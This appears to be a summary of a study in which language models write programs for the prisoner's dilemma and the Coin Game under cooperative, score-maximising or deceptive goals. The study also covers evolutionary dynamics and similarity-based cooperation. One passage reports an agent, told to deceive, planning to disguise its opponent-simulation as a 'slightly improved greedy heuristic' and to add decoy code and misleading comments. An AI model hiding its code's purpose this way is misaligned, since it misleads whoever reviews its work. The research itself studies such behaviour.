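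The model was given one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that helped. GPT-4o, another model, then classified the programs. Programs written for the cooperative goal mostly defended against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. Those written for the deceptive goal focused most on exploiting weaknesses, and only they used feints (code written to mislead) with any frequency. From the second stage on, GPT-4o classed only 9.9 per cent of strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

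Deception brought little advantage. All three types scored best against cooperative opponents, and the deceptive and plain score-maximising types exploited these opponents only moderately. The plain score-maximisers did best in the Coin Game.

In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose the best move, while disguising this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". It also planned to add a decoy function and misleading comments, but the finished program had neither, so a careful reader could find the simulation in the code. The opponent never saw the plan, which would have revealed the program's purpose immediately.

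After the first stage, the programs examined the opponent's current code much less and relied on the record of play instead. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler and ended up close to tit for tat, which works without access to code. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play. In the Coin Game the programs grew more complex until just before the end.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate how a population of the three types would evolve. If xᵢ is the share of type i, it changes at the rate

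dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (average payoff of type i − average payoff of the population).

In the Coin Game, score-maximisers took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, entirely cooperative and entirely deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. The paper calls these results approximate program equilibria, which is generous because the simulation compares only three sets of instructions and doesn't test whether some other program would do better.

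A further experiment tested whether models could write a less fragile version of Tennenholtz's program. It drew on *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), in which players cooperate if their policies are similar enough. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to judge how similar the other's code was to their own, and the programs played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each of ten runs. They cooperated in 85.5 per cent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on a strategy such as tit for tat if the code comparison was inconclusive. Programs that followed this advice could have cooperated just as often without recognising any similarity.
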